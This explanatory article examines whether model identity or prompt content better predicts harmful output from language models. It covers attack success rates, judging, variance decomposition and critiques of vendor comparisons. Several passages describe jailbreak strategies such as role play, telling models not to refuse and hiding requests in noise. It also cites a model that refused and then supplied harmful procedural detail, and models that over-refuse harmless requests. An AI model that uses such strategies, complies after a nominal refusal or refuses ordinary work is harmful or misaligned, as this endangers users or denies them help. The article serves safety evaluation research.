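# Does the Model or the Prompt Better Predict Harmful Output from Language Models?

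## What "model identity" and "prompt content" mean

Large language models sometimes produce text that could help someone commit a crime, spread a falsehood or hurt themselves. How often they do so depends on the model and on what the user asks. Suppose a company keeps a log of responses and has to guess which ones are harmful without reading them. It can look at only one column of the log, either the name of the model that wrote each response or the prompt that each response answers. The question is which column would let it guess more accurately.

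The answer depends on what "model" and "prompt" mean. A model's name can refer to a set of trained weights or to a whole commercial service, and "the prompt" can mean a topic, a trick, a particular sentence or the instructions wrapped around it. The cleanest data for comparing the two come from a crossed design, in which every model receives every prompt, so no model gets an easier set than another. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026), a test of social harm, gave the same 901 prompts to each of eleven models. Each response has one model label and one prompt label, so researchers can fairly compare how well each label predicts harm.

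### Rates, prompt sets and judges

The harmful-output rate is the share of a model's responses to a specified set of prompts that a specified judge marks as harmful. When people write the prompts to get past a model's safeguards, a practice called red teaming or jailbreaking, this share is called the attack success rate. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a classifier, which may be as crude as a search for phrases like "I can't help with that".

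Both rates depend on the prompts as well as the model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity defined over a population of harmful requests, so changing the population changes the quantity being estimated. In one published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, they found a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model could answer without violating its vendor's policy under any reasonable reading. A set with many prompts like that makes a helpful model look dangerous.

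The counting rule also affects the measured success rate, even when the model stays the same. Some studies take one response per request, while others take many and count the request as a success for the attacker if any response gets through. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

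Judges draw the line of harm in different places. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that, when asked for fake news, writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that it is false. A phrase search counts this as a successful attack because the response contains no refusal, but a human reader may decide that it could not plausibly hurt anyone. The paper distinguishes whether the model did what the request asked from whether the output could cause harm. Its labelling rule weighs the two differently depending on the request. For weapons or hacking, a response that lays out steps counts as harmful even if the steps would fail, while fake news must be capable of doing damage. Judges also make plain mistakes, sometimes more on one model's output than on another's.

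A refusal is a response in which the model declines to supply what the request asks for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) instructs its judge to count a safety warning or a pointer to a legal alternative as a refusal, provided the harmful content is absent. A response that voices concern but then supplies the content is not a refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, add separate classes for clarifying questions and for "safe help", meaning limited assistance where full compliance would be unsafe, so a response that is not a refusal is not necessarily harmful.

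A response that begins with a refusal can still be harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, describes a case in which the model declined to name an injection dose but then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's grading, which it calls deliberately conservative, flagged many similar responses for their procedural detail.

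A model that refuses every request has a harmful-output rate of zero, so testers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of over-refusal in models that process audio, gives the example of a model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process because of the word "kill". People can disagree about which requests are harmless. *Blind Refusal* (2026) considers requests for help getting around an unjust or absurd rule. The usual over-refusal tests leave these out because they involve rule-breaking, but the paper argues that a model makes a moral error if it refuses them all regardless of the rule's merits. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) recommends publishing both how harmful a model's responses are when it engages and how often it engages.

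### What a model's name covers

Model identity is the label of the system being tested, made up of its vendor, family, version and endpoint (the specific service through which the tester reaches it). The label covers the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training, including any safety training. It may also cover filters that the vendor runs on requests or responses, instructions that the vendor adds but hides from the user, and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is.

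Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have different names but identical weights. Fable, the version on general release, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted customers. If a log contained virology questions that Mythos answered and Fable's safeguards blocked, the model column would predict the outcome very well, even though none of the difference would come from the weights.

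One model name can also cover several test conditions. Anthropic reports results for Claude Fable 5.1 through its programming interface with no system prompt (the instructions a deployer places before the user's request), and separately on claude.ai with a near-final version of that product's system prompt. A table that lists "Claude Fable 5.1" only once gives results for one of these conditions without labeling which.

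Model identity can therefore predict harm without showing which part of the bundle causes it. This may not matter to a buyer choosing between finished products, who gets the whole bundle anyway. But an engineer who wants to reduce the rate of harmful output needs to know whether to retrain the model or adjust a filter, and finding out requires changing one part while holding the others constant.

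The system prompt does not fit neatly into either category. Chouldechova and colleagues list it with temperature among the settings of the system, while Gupta and Tanwisuth treat it as the context of the request and deliberately vary it. The same instruction could therefore count as part of the model in one study and part of the prompt in another. A workable rule is to classify system prompts by who controls them, counting those the tester can read and rewrite as prompt content and those the vendor adds unseen as model identity.

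### Four meanings of prompt content

A user who wants help building a fake bank website to steal passwords could ask for that help as dialogue for a novel. At least four facts about this prompt might help predict the response.

The harm category is the kind of damage at stake, here fraud. There is no agreed list of categories. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark from the industry body MLCommons, uses 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, privacy, hate, and suicide and self-harm. Van Doren and Ford use three, and *HarmProfile*, a dataset of harmful model outputs, has 15, divided into 57 subcategories.

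The attack strategy is the method used to get past the safeguards, here the pretence of fiction. Chouldechova and colleagues write it as a transformation τ that turns a base prompt P into τ(P), so one request can be paired with many strategies, and vice versa. Of the 726 prompts that Van Doren and Ford collected from 26 red teamers, 254 used role play or a hypothetical persona, 108 told the model not to give its usual refusals, and 66 hid the request in noise.

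The exact wording is the request as the user typed it. Logs usually give each distinct prompt its own identification number, which stands for everything particular to that text, such as how specific it is, how openly it states a bad purpose, and whether it contains a word that sets off a filter.

The surrounding instructions are what the model receives along with the request, mainly the system prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth test each request under eight families of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity. One family urges direct answers, another urges refusal, and another asks for clarification. Because the user's words stay the same, any change in behaviour comes from the system prompt.

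Studies often report on "the prompt" after measuring only one of these, and which one they measure can reverse the answer. The table below uses invented figures to show how. It gives the percentage of harmful responses when two models each answer four prompts many times.

| Prompt | Category | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| 2 | Fraud | 55% | 75% | 65% |
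| 3 | Weapons | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| 4 | Weapons | 55% | 75% | 65% |

Model A averages 30% and Model B 50%, a gap of 20 percentage points. Fraud and weapons both average 40%, so knowing the category doesn't help predict the result. But within each category, the two prompts are 50 points apart. The model therefore predicts these responses better than the category does but less well than the exact prompt does, so a study's conclusion will depend on which of the two it compares with the model.

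Part of this comes from how specific each label is. Every prompt in the table belongs to one category, so knowing the exact prompt also means knowing its category. Within the log, the exact prompt therefore always predicts at least as well as the category. But an identification number can't help predict the output from a prompt that nobody has tried yet, while a category or strategy might.

### Three versions of the question

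Even with model identity and prompt content defined, "which matters more" can mean different things. A baseball analogy helps to separate these meanings. The batter stands for the model, the pitcher for the prompt, and a hit for a harmful response.

One version of the question is whether model identity or prompt content accounts for more of the variation among single responses. *A Variance Explanation Paradox* (Abelson, 1985) calculates the equivalent for baseball, and finds that differences in skill between batters explain about one third of 1% of the variation in whether an American major-league batter gets a hit in a single turn at bat. The median guess among the Yale psychologists Abelson asked was 25%. The figure is so small because even the best hitters fail most of the time and weaker hitters do only slightly worse, so the result of a single turn depends mostly on other things. Similarly,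 knowing that one model has a harmful-output rate of 2% and another 1% helps very little in picking out the harmful response from a log, since nearly everything either model writes is harmless.

Another version of the question is which source matters more for a model's average over many prompts. In Abelson's illustration, a strong hitter gets 320 hits in 1,000 turns at bat and a weak one gets 220, so a difference that was nearly invisible in one turn can decide a season. Over a million requests like those in the test, the model with the 2% rate will produce 10,000 more harmful responses than the other model. Any single prompt hardly affects the average, but the mix of prompts does. A batter who faces only poor pitchers will have a misleadingly high batting average, and a model that is asked only about recipes will have a misleadingly low rate of harmful responses.

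The remaining version of the question is whether the model or the prompt better predicts responses to new prompts or from new models. When the prompt is new, only the model has its own record to go on, though the prompt's category or strategy may also have one. When the model is new, the prompt has a record but the model doesn't, though its vendor's earlier models may offer a hint. So the column that best describes last month's log may not help predict next month's, and a study that tests its predictions on the same responses used to develop them will not reveal this.

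These versions of the question can have different answers in the same data. Someone deciding which individual messages to send for human review needs the version about single responses. A company choosing a model for a service with heavy traffic needs the version about averages. It also needs the version about prediction if the service will attract prompts unlike those in any test.

### Log-odds

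The effects of models and prompts are awkward to add up as percentages, because a prompt that raises one model's rate of harmful responses by 10 points cannot do the same to a model already at 95%. Most of the statistical models in this field therefore use log-odds. If p is the probability that a response is harmful, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A rate of 5% becomes ln(0.05/0.95), or about −2.9, and a rate of 50% becomes ln(1), or 0. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so effects can be added without producing impossible rates. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a rate of 5% to about 12.5%, and a rate of 50% to about 73%.

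The choice of scale affects which differences look large. Suppose the rate of harmful output is 1% for one model and 5% for another, and 50% for one prompt and 60% for another. The prompts differ more in percentage points (10 versus 4), but the models differ about four times as much in log-odds (about 1.65 versus 0.41).

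## How variation is divided between models and prompts

Suppose three models each answer the same four prompts many times, and a judge marks every response as harmful or harmless. The table gives an invented harmful-output rate for each cell, meaning each combination of a model and a prompt.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0% | 10% | 30% | 13.3% |
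| 3 | 10% | 30% | 70% | 36.7% |
| 4 | 30% | 60% | 90% | 60.0% |
| Average | 10% | 25% | 50% | 28.3% |

Both the model and the prompt clearly matter here, and sums of squares are one way to measure how much. The total sum of squares is 9,967, found by adding up the squared differences between each of the twelve rates and the overall average of 28.3. The models' part uses the model averages instead, counting each one four times because it stands for four rates: 4 × [(10 − 28.3)² + (25 − 28.3)² + (50 − 28.3)²], or 3,267. The same calculation for the prompt averages, each counted three times, gives 5,767.

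That leaves 933 for the model-by-prompt interaction, the part of a rate that the model and prompt averages don't account for. If the averages explained everything, Model C's rate on prompt 3 would be its own average plus the prompt's average minus the overall average, or 50 + 36.7 − 28.3 = 58.3%. Its actual rate is 70%, which is worse than the averages predict. Dividing each part by the total attributes 33% of the variation to the models, 58% to the prompts and 9% to the interaction.

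Dropping prompts 1 and 4 raises the models' share of the variation to 67% and lowers the prompts' share to 26%, leaving 7% for the interaction. This reverses the earlier result, even though the models and their responses to the two remaining prompts are unchanged. The prompt averages now range only from 13% to 37%, rather than from 3% to 60%, while the model averages are about as far apart as before. With only prompts 1 and 4, the models' share is 18% and the prompts' share is 72%.

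The choice of prompts strongly affects how much of the variation is attributed to models and how much to prompts. Test designers often remove prompts that every model refuses or every model answers, because these do not help to rank the models. Removing them also makes differences between models look more important.

These shares describe variation among rates. Single responses also vary by chance. Model B, for example, answers prompt 4 harmfully six times in ten. If one picks a model and a prompt at random and draws one response, chance accounts for 59% of the variance in the outcome, prompts for 24%, models for 13% and the interaction for 4%. Prompts still account for nearly twice as much as models, but most single outcomes would remain uncertain even if one knew both the model and the prompt, much as in Abelson's baseball example.

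### The crossed mixed-effects model

Sums of squares describe one table. They also work in percentage points, and here the averages predict a rate of −15% for Model A on prompt 1. To avoid this, and to estimate how much models and prompts vary beyond the ones in the test, researchers can fit a crossed logistic mixed-effects model:

log-odds(pᵢⱼ) = μ + Mᵢ + Pⱼ + Iᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that model i gives a harmful response to prompt j. The mean, μ, is the log-odds for a typical model on a typical prompt. Mᵢ is how much model i raises or lowers the log-odds across all prompts, and Pⱼ is how much prompt j does so across all models. Iᵢⱼ is the interaction, the further change specific to model i on prompt j. If μ is −3, a typical model gives a harmful response to a typical prompt about 5% of the time. A permissive model with M = 1 and a dangerous prompt with P = 2 raise the log-odds to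 0, a probability of 50%, and an interaction of 0.5 raises the probability to 62%.

Under the statistical model, the M values come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance Var(M), and the P and I values come from normal distributions with mean zero and variances Var(P) and Var(I). Fitting the model to data gives estimates of these three variances, which are called the variance components. A large Var(M) means that language models differ widely from one another.

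Dividing the variation also requires a variance for chance, because the equation gives only the probability that a response is harmful. Statisticians imagine that each response has a hidden score, measured on what is called the latent scale. The score equals the log-odds plus a random amount, and the response is harmful when the score is above zero. For the probabilities to match the equation, the random amount must follow the standard logistic distribution, which has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. This residual variance is the same in every dataset.

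The models' share of the variance is Var(M) / [Var(M) + Var(P) + Var(I) + π²/3], and the other shares have the same denominator. With invented variances of 1 for models, 4 for prompts and 0.5 for the interaction, the total is 8.79, of which models account for 11%, prompts 46%, the interaction 6% and chance 37%. Some analysts leave out the π²/3, which changes the first three shares to 18%, 73% and 9%. The prompt variance is four times the model variance under either convention, so the ratio is safer to compare across studies than the shares.

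Generalizability theory can extend the equation with terms for other sources of variation, such as the judge. Item response theory uses a similar equation to estimate where each model and prompt falls on the scale.

### Repeated runs

A study that collects only one response from each model to each prompt cannot separate the interaction between model and prompt from chance. Suppose Model C gives a harmful response the only time it is tested on prompt 2. It might respond harmfully to that prompt 30% of the time, or it might have a particular weakness for it and do so every time. Fifty more tries would distinguish the two, with about 15 harmful responses in the first case and 50 in the second.

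*DEPART* (2026), a study of how models perform across languages, has only one observation for each combination of model, benchmark and language. It omits the three-way interaction on the grounds that including it would only relabel noise. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which compares the scores that different providers' models assign to the same texts, attributes 34.4% of the variation to the texts, 33.4% to the providers and 32.2% to a residual. That residual contains both noise and real differences in how particular models score particular texts, so the interaction could account for anywhere from nearly none to nearly a third of the total variation.

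If an analysis has no term for the interaction between model and prompt, the variation from that interaction is counted in the residual. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) fits separate terms for brand, language, provider and prompt but none for their interactions, and it cautions that its residual is therefore not purely variation between repeated runs. Researchers who take only one output per prompt may also mistake random variation between outputs for an effect of wording, and so overestimate how much prompts matter, as *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out.

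The number of runs needed depends on the true rate of harmful output. The observed rate in a cell with true rate p and r runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/r. At a true rate of 50%, the standard deviation is 22 percentage points with five runs and 10 with 25. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that analysts who treat observed cell averages as exact should have at least 20 to 30 responses in most cells and under five in very few. With less data, it recommends partial pooling, which pulls noisy cells towards the overall pattern. Mixed-effects models do this automatically. The runs must also be able to differ, because repeating a prompt with randomness set to zero may return the same answer each time, which wouldn't show how often users at ordinary settings would get a harmful one.

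### A published template

In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) applied nearly the whole procedure to a different subject. They asked ten open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) to rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how arousing a word is or how closely it relates to morality. Each model rated each word five times with random sampling on, for a total of about 5.4 million ratings per scale.

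Their equation has the same form as the one above, with words in place of prompts and ratings in place of log-odds. On average, differences between words that all the models agreed on accounted for 32.1% of the variance. The model-by-word interaction accounted for 16.9%, and the remaining 51% came from noise and the models' general tendencies to rate high or low. The interaction's share varied widely with the quality being rated. It was 4.8% when the models rated how positive a word is, and 34.0% when the same models rated how masculine or feminine it is. A study of harm could easily find a similar spread between, say, fraud and self-harm.

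An estimated variance cannot be negative, so noise alone can produce a small estimate of the interaction. To check, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated 100 datasets per scale with the interaction set to zero and fitted the full equation to each. The estimated interaction stayed below 0.033% of the variance in these simulations, far less than they had observed in the real data. They also found that a model's peculiarities on one scale were easier to predict from its own peculiarities on the other 13 than from those of other models. At least in word ratings, then, part of the interaction is a stable trait of the model, and such a trait could help predict responses to new prompts.

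A study of harmful output would need to change this design in two ways. It would need the logistic version of the equation, because the outcome is yes or no. It would also need to keep refusals as data. When a model refused to rate a word, Kriegmair and Wulff sent the request again with wording meant to overcome the refusal, which was sensible because their aim was to collect ratings.

### Why rankings can be stable when prompts dominate

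In the worked example, prompts account for 58% of the variation and models for 33%, but the models rank in nearly the same order on every prompt. Model C has the highest rate on all four prompts, and Model B has a higher rate than Model A on all but the first, where both rates are zero.

The reason is that a prompt's main effect cancels when all the models answer the same prompts. Subtracting Model B's log-odds on prompt j from Model C's gives

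(μ + M_C + Pⱼ + I_Cj) − (μ + M_B + Pⱼ + I_Bj) = M_C − M_B + I_Cj − I_Bj

and Pⱼ has gone. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, make the equivalent point about experiments on people. A slow participant is slow in both conditions, which moves both averages by the same amount and leaves the difference between them alone.

Testing models on the same prompts can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. The invented variance components from before were 4 for prompts and 0.5 for the interaction. If two models answer the same 100 prompts, each enough times to make chance negligible, the error in the difference between their average log-odds has a variance of 2 × 0.5/100, or a standard deviation of 0.1. If each model instead gets its own random set of 100, the prompt effects no longer cancel, so the variance is 2 × 4.5/100 and the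 standard deviation is 0.3. Each model would then need 900 prompts to match the precision of the shared set.

The variation left after the subtraction is the interaction between model and prompt, which can change how models rank. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding without changing their meaning, such as by adding typos or extra spaces. A single type of alteration changed the relative ranking of the models in 63% of cases. Some of those changes probably involved models with nearly equal scores, whose order can change with small shifts in score, and the study measured whether answers were correct rather than whether they were harmful. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a ranking based on only one phrasing of each request.

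The average effect of a prompt change can also be near zero when the interaction between model and prompt is large. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), models judged who was to blame in stories about personal conflicts. Switching the stories from English to Chinese had almost no average effect on the verdicts, because some models became more lenient and others harsher.

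### Fixed and random effects

Whether to treat Mᵢ and Pⱼ as draws from a larger population depends on what the researcher wants to know. A fixed effect belongs to the particular model or prompt tested, which another study could test again. With a random effect, the models or prompts tested are a sample, and the researcher wants to learn about the population they came from.

The psychologist Herbert Clark made this distinction a central issue in language research in 1973. Consider an experiment on whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs, with a few words of each kind. Researchers then routinely treated the participants as a sample of people, but treated the words as if no others existed. Clark argued, in Barr and colleagues' summary, that words have idiosyncrasies as people do. If the chosen nouns happen to be unusually easy, every participant will be faster on them, and adding participants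 will only make the researcher more confident in a result that another set of nouns would not reproduce. This mistake became known as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Forster and Dickinson simulated its effects in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, the usual tests produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended, which for a test with an intended rate of 5% means at least half the time.

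Researchers can make the same mistake in safety tests. A study may collect thousands of responses from a few dozen prompts, but it still has only a few dozen prompts from which to generalize to others. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies Clark's argument and the mixed-effects remedy to the evaluation of language models. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026), which compares safety across six languages, treats prompt identity as a random effect because the same prompts recur in every language, and counting each recurrence as independent evidence would produce too many false positives.

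Models can be treated either as fixed or as a sample, depending on the question. A company choosing among three named products wants to know about those three, so it should treat the models as fixed and the prompts as a sample of what its users will send. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) also treat models as fixed in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They tested how well six models could tell their own words from a user's, and compared each model's stated confidence with that of one baseline model, finding odds ratios from 0.44 to 17.85. This very wide spread describes only those six models, and estimating how much models in general differ requires treating them as a sample.

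The choice between fixed and random effects also determines which errors more data can reduce. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test items, prompt variants and repeated runs as random, and the model and temperature setting as fixed. Averaging over more items or runs reduces the error from the random sources, but testing one model on more prompts doesn't show how other models would behave. Interactions are usually best treated as random because there are often too many to estimate separately. *DEPART* has seven models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages, which form hundreds of pairs, and a separate fixed estimate for each pair would mostly fit noise.

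### Partial eta squared

Many papers report partial eta squared for each factor, which is the factor's sum of squares divided by the factor and error sums of squares combined. The denominator leaves out the other factors, but readers often mistake the result for the factor's share of the total variation. That share is ordinary eta squared, the factor's sum of squares divided by the total sum of squares.

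In the worked example, with the interaction serving as the error, partial eta squared is 3,267 / (3,267 + 933), or 78%, for models, and 5,767 / (5,767 + 933), or 86%, for prompts. These figures add up to 164% because they are not shares of the same total. Each measures a factor's share of the variation that remains after the other factor's contribution is removed. Models explain only a third of the total variation here, so a paper that reports a partial eta squared of 78% for models has not shown that they explain most of it. Readers can calculate shares of the total only if the paper also gives the sums of squares or enough information to work them out.

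Test statistics cause similar confusion. Ranjan and colleagues call model identity by far the dominant predictor of confidence, citing a chi-squared statistic of 17,620.6. A statistic that large leaves no doubt that the six models differ. But it grows with the number of observations, here 72,000, so it doesn't show what share of the variation lies between models.

### Percentages and log-odds give different shares

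Suppose that one model's log-odds of harmful output are always 2 higher than another's. On a mild prompt, their harmful-output rates are about 7% and 1%. On a more dangerous prompt, the rates are 88% and 50%. In log-odds, the gap between the models is the same on both prompts, so there is no interaction, and models account for 16% of the variation and prompts for 84%. In percentage points, the gap is 6 points on the mild prompt and 38 on the dangerous one, so models account for 10% of the variation, prompts for 85%, and the interaction between them for 5%.

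Models can differ by only a few percentage points on a prompt when their average harmful-output rate is close to 0% or 100%. *Too long; didn't solve* (Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy, 2026), which studied how often five models failed at difficult mathematics problems, notes that the variance between models on a problem can never exceed μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average failure rate on that problem. By the same formula, if the average harmful-output rate on a prompt is 2%, the standard deviation between models cannot exceed 14 percentage points, compared with 50 points when the average is 50%. A test full of prompts that almost every model refuses will therefore show small differences in percentage points, even if one model's safeguards fail ten times as often as another's.

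Log-odds have the opposite problem. They stretch differences near zero, and the log-odds of a rate of exactly zero, which occurs in three cells of the worked example, are minus infinity. A common fix is to add half a response to the counts of harmful and harmless responses in each cell. If each rate comes from 100 responses, this gives shares of 35% for models, 61% for prompts and 4% for the interaction. If each comes from 1,000 responses, the shares are 33%, 58% and 10%, although the rates in the table are identical. With this fix, zero out of 1,000 has much lower log-odds than zero out of 100, and that alone more than doubles the interaction. The mixed-effects model does not need the fix, because it uses the counts directly, but its estimate of how far a cell with no harmful responses lies below the others still depends on its assumption of normality.

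Percentages are useful for estimating how many harmful responses to expect, while log-odds are better for comparing the strength of safeguards when failures are rare. A study should state which scale it used and, ideally, check whether its conclusion holds on the other.

### How the number of models limits the answer

The precision of an estimate of how much models vary depends mainly on the number of models tested, and most studies test few. Adding prompts does little to improve it. If the averages of n models are independent draws from a normal distribution and are known precisely, the 95% interval for the between-model variance runs from (n − 1)/χ²₀.₉₇₅ to (n − 1)/χ²₀.₀₂₅ times the estimate. Here χ²₀.₉₇₅ and χ²₀.₀₂₅ cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

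| Number of models | Lower end (multiple of the estimate) | Upper end (multiple of the estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 39.5 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 13 | 0.51 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 1.55 |

Suppose a study of four models estimates that the variance between prompts is twice the variance between models. The true variance between models could be about a third of the estimate, which would make the variance between prompts six times as large. It could also be nearly 14 times the estimate, which would make the variance between models about seven times that between prompts. Such a study can show which of its four models is safest, but not whether models or prompts vary more in general.

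The five models that Cabrera and colleagues tested had average failure rates from 42% to 86%, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. By the same formula, the standard deviation among models of this kind could be from 10 to 46 points. The paper describes its cross-model results as specific to the models tested.

The same formula applies to prompts, which are much easier to collect. If SHARP's 901 prompts were independent draws, the interval for the variance between them would extend only about 10% either side of the estimate, while the interval for its eleven models would run from half the estimate to three times it. Nearly all the uncertainty about whether models or prompts vary more would come from the estimate for models.

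Even these intervals are too narrow, because models are often related. Two models from one vendor are likely to share training data, safety training and a refusal policy, so the second adds less information than a model from another vendor would. Kriegmair and Wulff's ten models include two from Alibaba and two from OpenAI, but their equation treats all ten as independent. If a study has three models from each of four vendors, and models from the same vendor behave almost identically, the twelve models provide little more information than four independent ones, and the table's row for four is a better guide than one for twelve. The analyst can add a term for the vendor, but must then estimate its variance from only four vendors. Prompts can be related too, and a thousand prompts generated from twenty templates may provide little more information about how much prompts vary than twenty prompts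 would.

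## Comparisons of vendors on shared prompt sets

*Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 20 commercial models from ten vendors on one set of prompts. The test ran in May and June 2025, and some of the models dated from 2024. Contreras works at Aymara, the company whose software wrote the prompts and judged the responses.

For each of ten domains of harm, Contreras wrote a short policy, such as a ban on giving medical or legal advice without a disclaimer. The software turned each policy into 25 prompts meant to provoke violations, and every model answered all 250 at its default settings. Contreras dropped 24 prompts after an automated check found that the judge had applied the policies inconsistently on them, which left 226 prompts and 4,520 responses. A person who could not see the judge's labels reviewed 226 of the responses and agreed with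 the judge on 93% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.85.

### Models and domains in the Aymara test

The safety score is the percentage of responses that comply with the policy, so the harmful-output rate is 100% minus the score. The models' average scores across the ten domains range from 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R. The domains' average scores across the 20 models range from 95.7% for misinformation to 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. The standard deviation is about 10 percentage points between models and 22 between domains.

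| Domain | Average score | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7% | 77.3% | 100% |
| Malicious use | 91.8% | 68.0% | 100% |
| Hate speech and bias | 91.1% | 68.2% | 100% |
| Illegal activities | 84.6% | 52.0% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 79.5% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Copyright | 76.6% | 27.3% | 100% |
| Child and animal abuse | 75.0% | 43.5% | 95.7% |
| Sexually explicit content | 60.0% | 8.7% | 100% |
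| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3% | 9.1% | 45.5% |

Command R, the worst model overall, scored 90.9% on misinformation, and Claude Haiku 3.5, the best, scored 45.5% on privacy and impersonation. The choice of model matters much more in some domains than in others, making a difference of at most 23 points on misinformation but 91 on sexually explicit content.

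Contreras ran one analysis of variance for models and another for domains. The F statistic, the ratio of the spread between group averages to the spread within groups, was 1.68 for models and 37.37 for domains. Contreras does not convert these values into shares of the variation, but the shares can be calculated from F and the degrees of freedom. For models the share is (19 × 1.68) / (19 × 1.68 + 180), or 15%, and the same formula gives 64% for domains. The remaining 21% is the model-by-domain interaction and chance combined.

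The paper also reports that no two models differ significantly after a correction for the number of pairs compared. Contreras attributes this to having only ten domain scores per model, but the choice of test is also a cause. A one-way analysis treats a model's ten domain scores as repeats of the same measurement, so it counts the large differences between domains as noise, even though they cancel when models are compared. Removing these differences from the error term raises F for models from 1.68 to about 6.5. The gap two models need to differ significantly then falls from about 40 points to about 21, and each of the top six models would differ significantly from each of the bottom three.

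These shares describe the 200 averages, one for each model in each domain. For single responses, the domain accounts for about 22% of the variance and the model for about 5%. The rest comes from chance, interactions and differences between prompts in the same domain. The exact prompt must account for at least the domain's 22%, but the published averages don't show how much more.

One domain, privacy and impersonation, accounts for more than half of the spread between domain averages. Without it, the domains' share of the variation falls from 64% to 42%. The policy for that domain forbids any content falsely attributed to a real person. Contreras notes that developers may see such content as creative or satirical, so a low score may reflect disagreement with the rule rather than a failed safeguard.

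The prompts are also more adversarial in some domains than in others. The sample prompts for misinformation include a polite question about whether vaccines cause autism, which a model can answer safely by telling the truth. For sexually explicit content, Contreras gave the software extra instructions to write realistic prompts with disguised intent. Some of the 36-point gap between these two domains may come from those instructions rather than from the subject.

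### Vendor identity and chance

Failure First, a research project on the safety of AI in robots and other physical systems, makes a much stronger claim for the vendor's importance. Its analysis of 21 models from 12 vendors, published on its own website without peer review, reports that the vendor explains 65.3% of the variance in attack success rates, while model size, measured in parameters, explains 1.1%.

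The analysis uses one average attack success rate per model, which removes the variation between prompts. Its 65.3% is not comparable to Aymara's 64% for domains, because the first is a share of the variation among models and the second is a share of the variation among combinations of model and domain.

Even as a statement about models, the figure is weak evidence. It is an ordinary eta squared, and any vendor with only one model in the data fits perfectly, because the vendor's average is that model's own rate. With 21 models spread over 12 vendors, several vendors must be in this position. If someone shuffled the 21 rates at random among the models, the vendor would still appear to explain, on average,

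(12 − 1) / (21 − 1) = 11/20 = 55%

of the variance. Failure First does not report this calculation, but it follows from the counts that the project gives. So do the usual tests. The F statistic is (0.653/11) / (0.347/9), or about 1.5, on 11 and 9 degrees of freedom. Chance would produce a value at least this high about a quarter of the time. Omega squared, which corrects eta squared for this bias, is

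(0.653 − 11 × 0.347/9) / (1 + 0.347/9)

or about 22%.

The same problem affects the project's main comparison, that the vendor predicts attack success 57.5 times better than size does. Size uses one degree of freedom, so chance alone would give it about 1/20, or 5%. Even if neither the vendor nor size mattered, the vendor would seem about 11 times as important.

Vendors may well differ a great deal. Anthropic's models averaged an attack success rate of 9.0%, and Nvidia's averaged 38.8%. But models from the same vendor can differ just as much. Three OpenAI models in the data had rates of 51.7%, 40.7% and 15.3%. The data include too few models per vendor to tell how much of the variation is due to the vendor.

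The vendors also did not all receive the same prompts, so part of the vendor effect could be due to the prompts. Failure First acknowledges this but argues that the effect is too large for prompt selection alone to explain. That argument is much weaker once chance accounts for 55%.

Failure First also reports a second analysis, which covers 15 providers and counts partial compliance as a success for the attacker. There the provider's share is 29.5%, with a p-value of 0.290. The analysis used 781 prompts but had only 2,768 usable results, fewer than four per prompt on average, so most prompts can have been tested on only a few providers.

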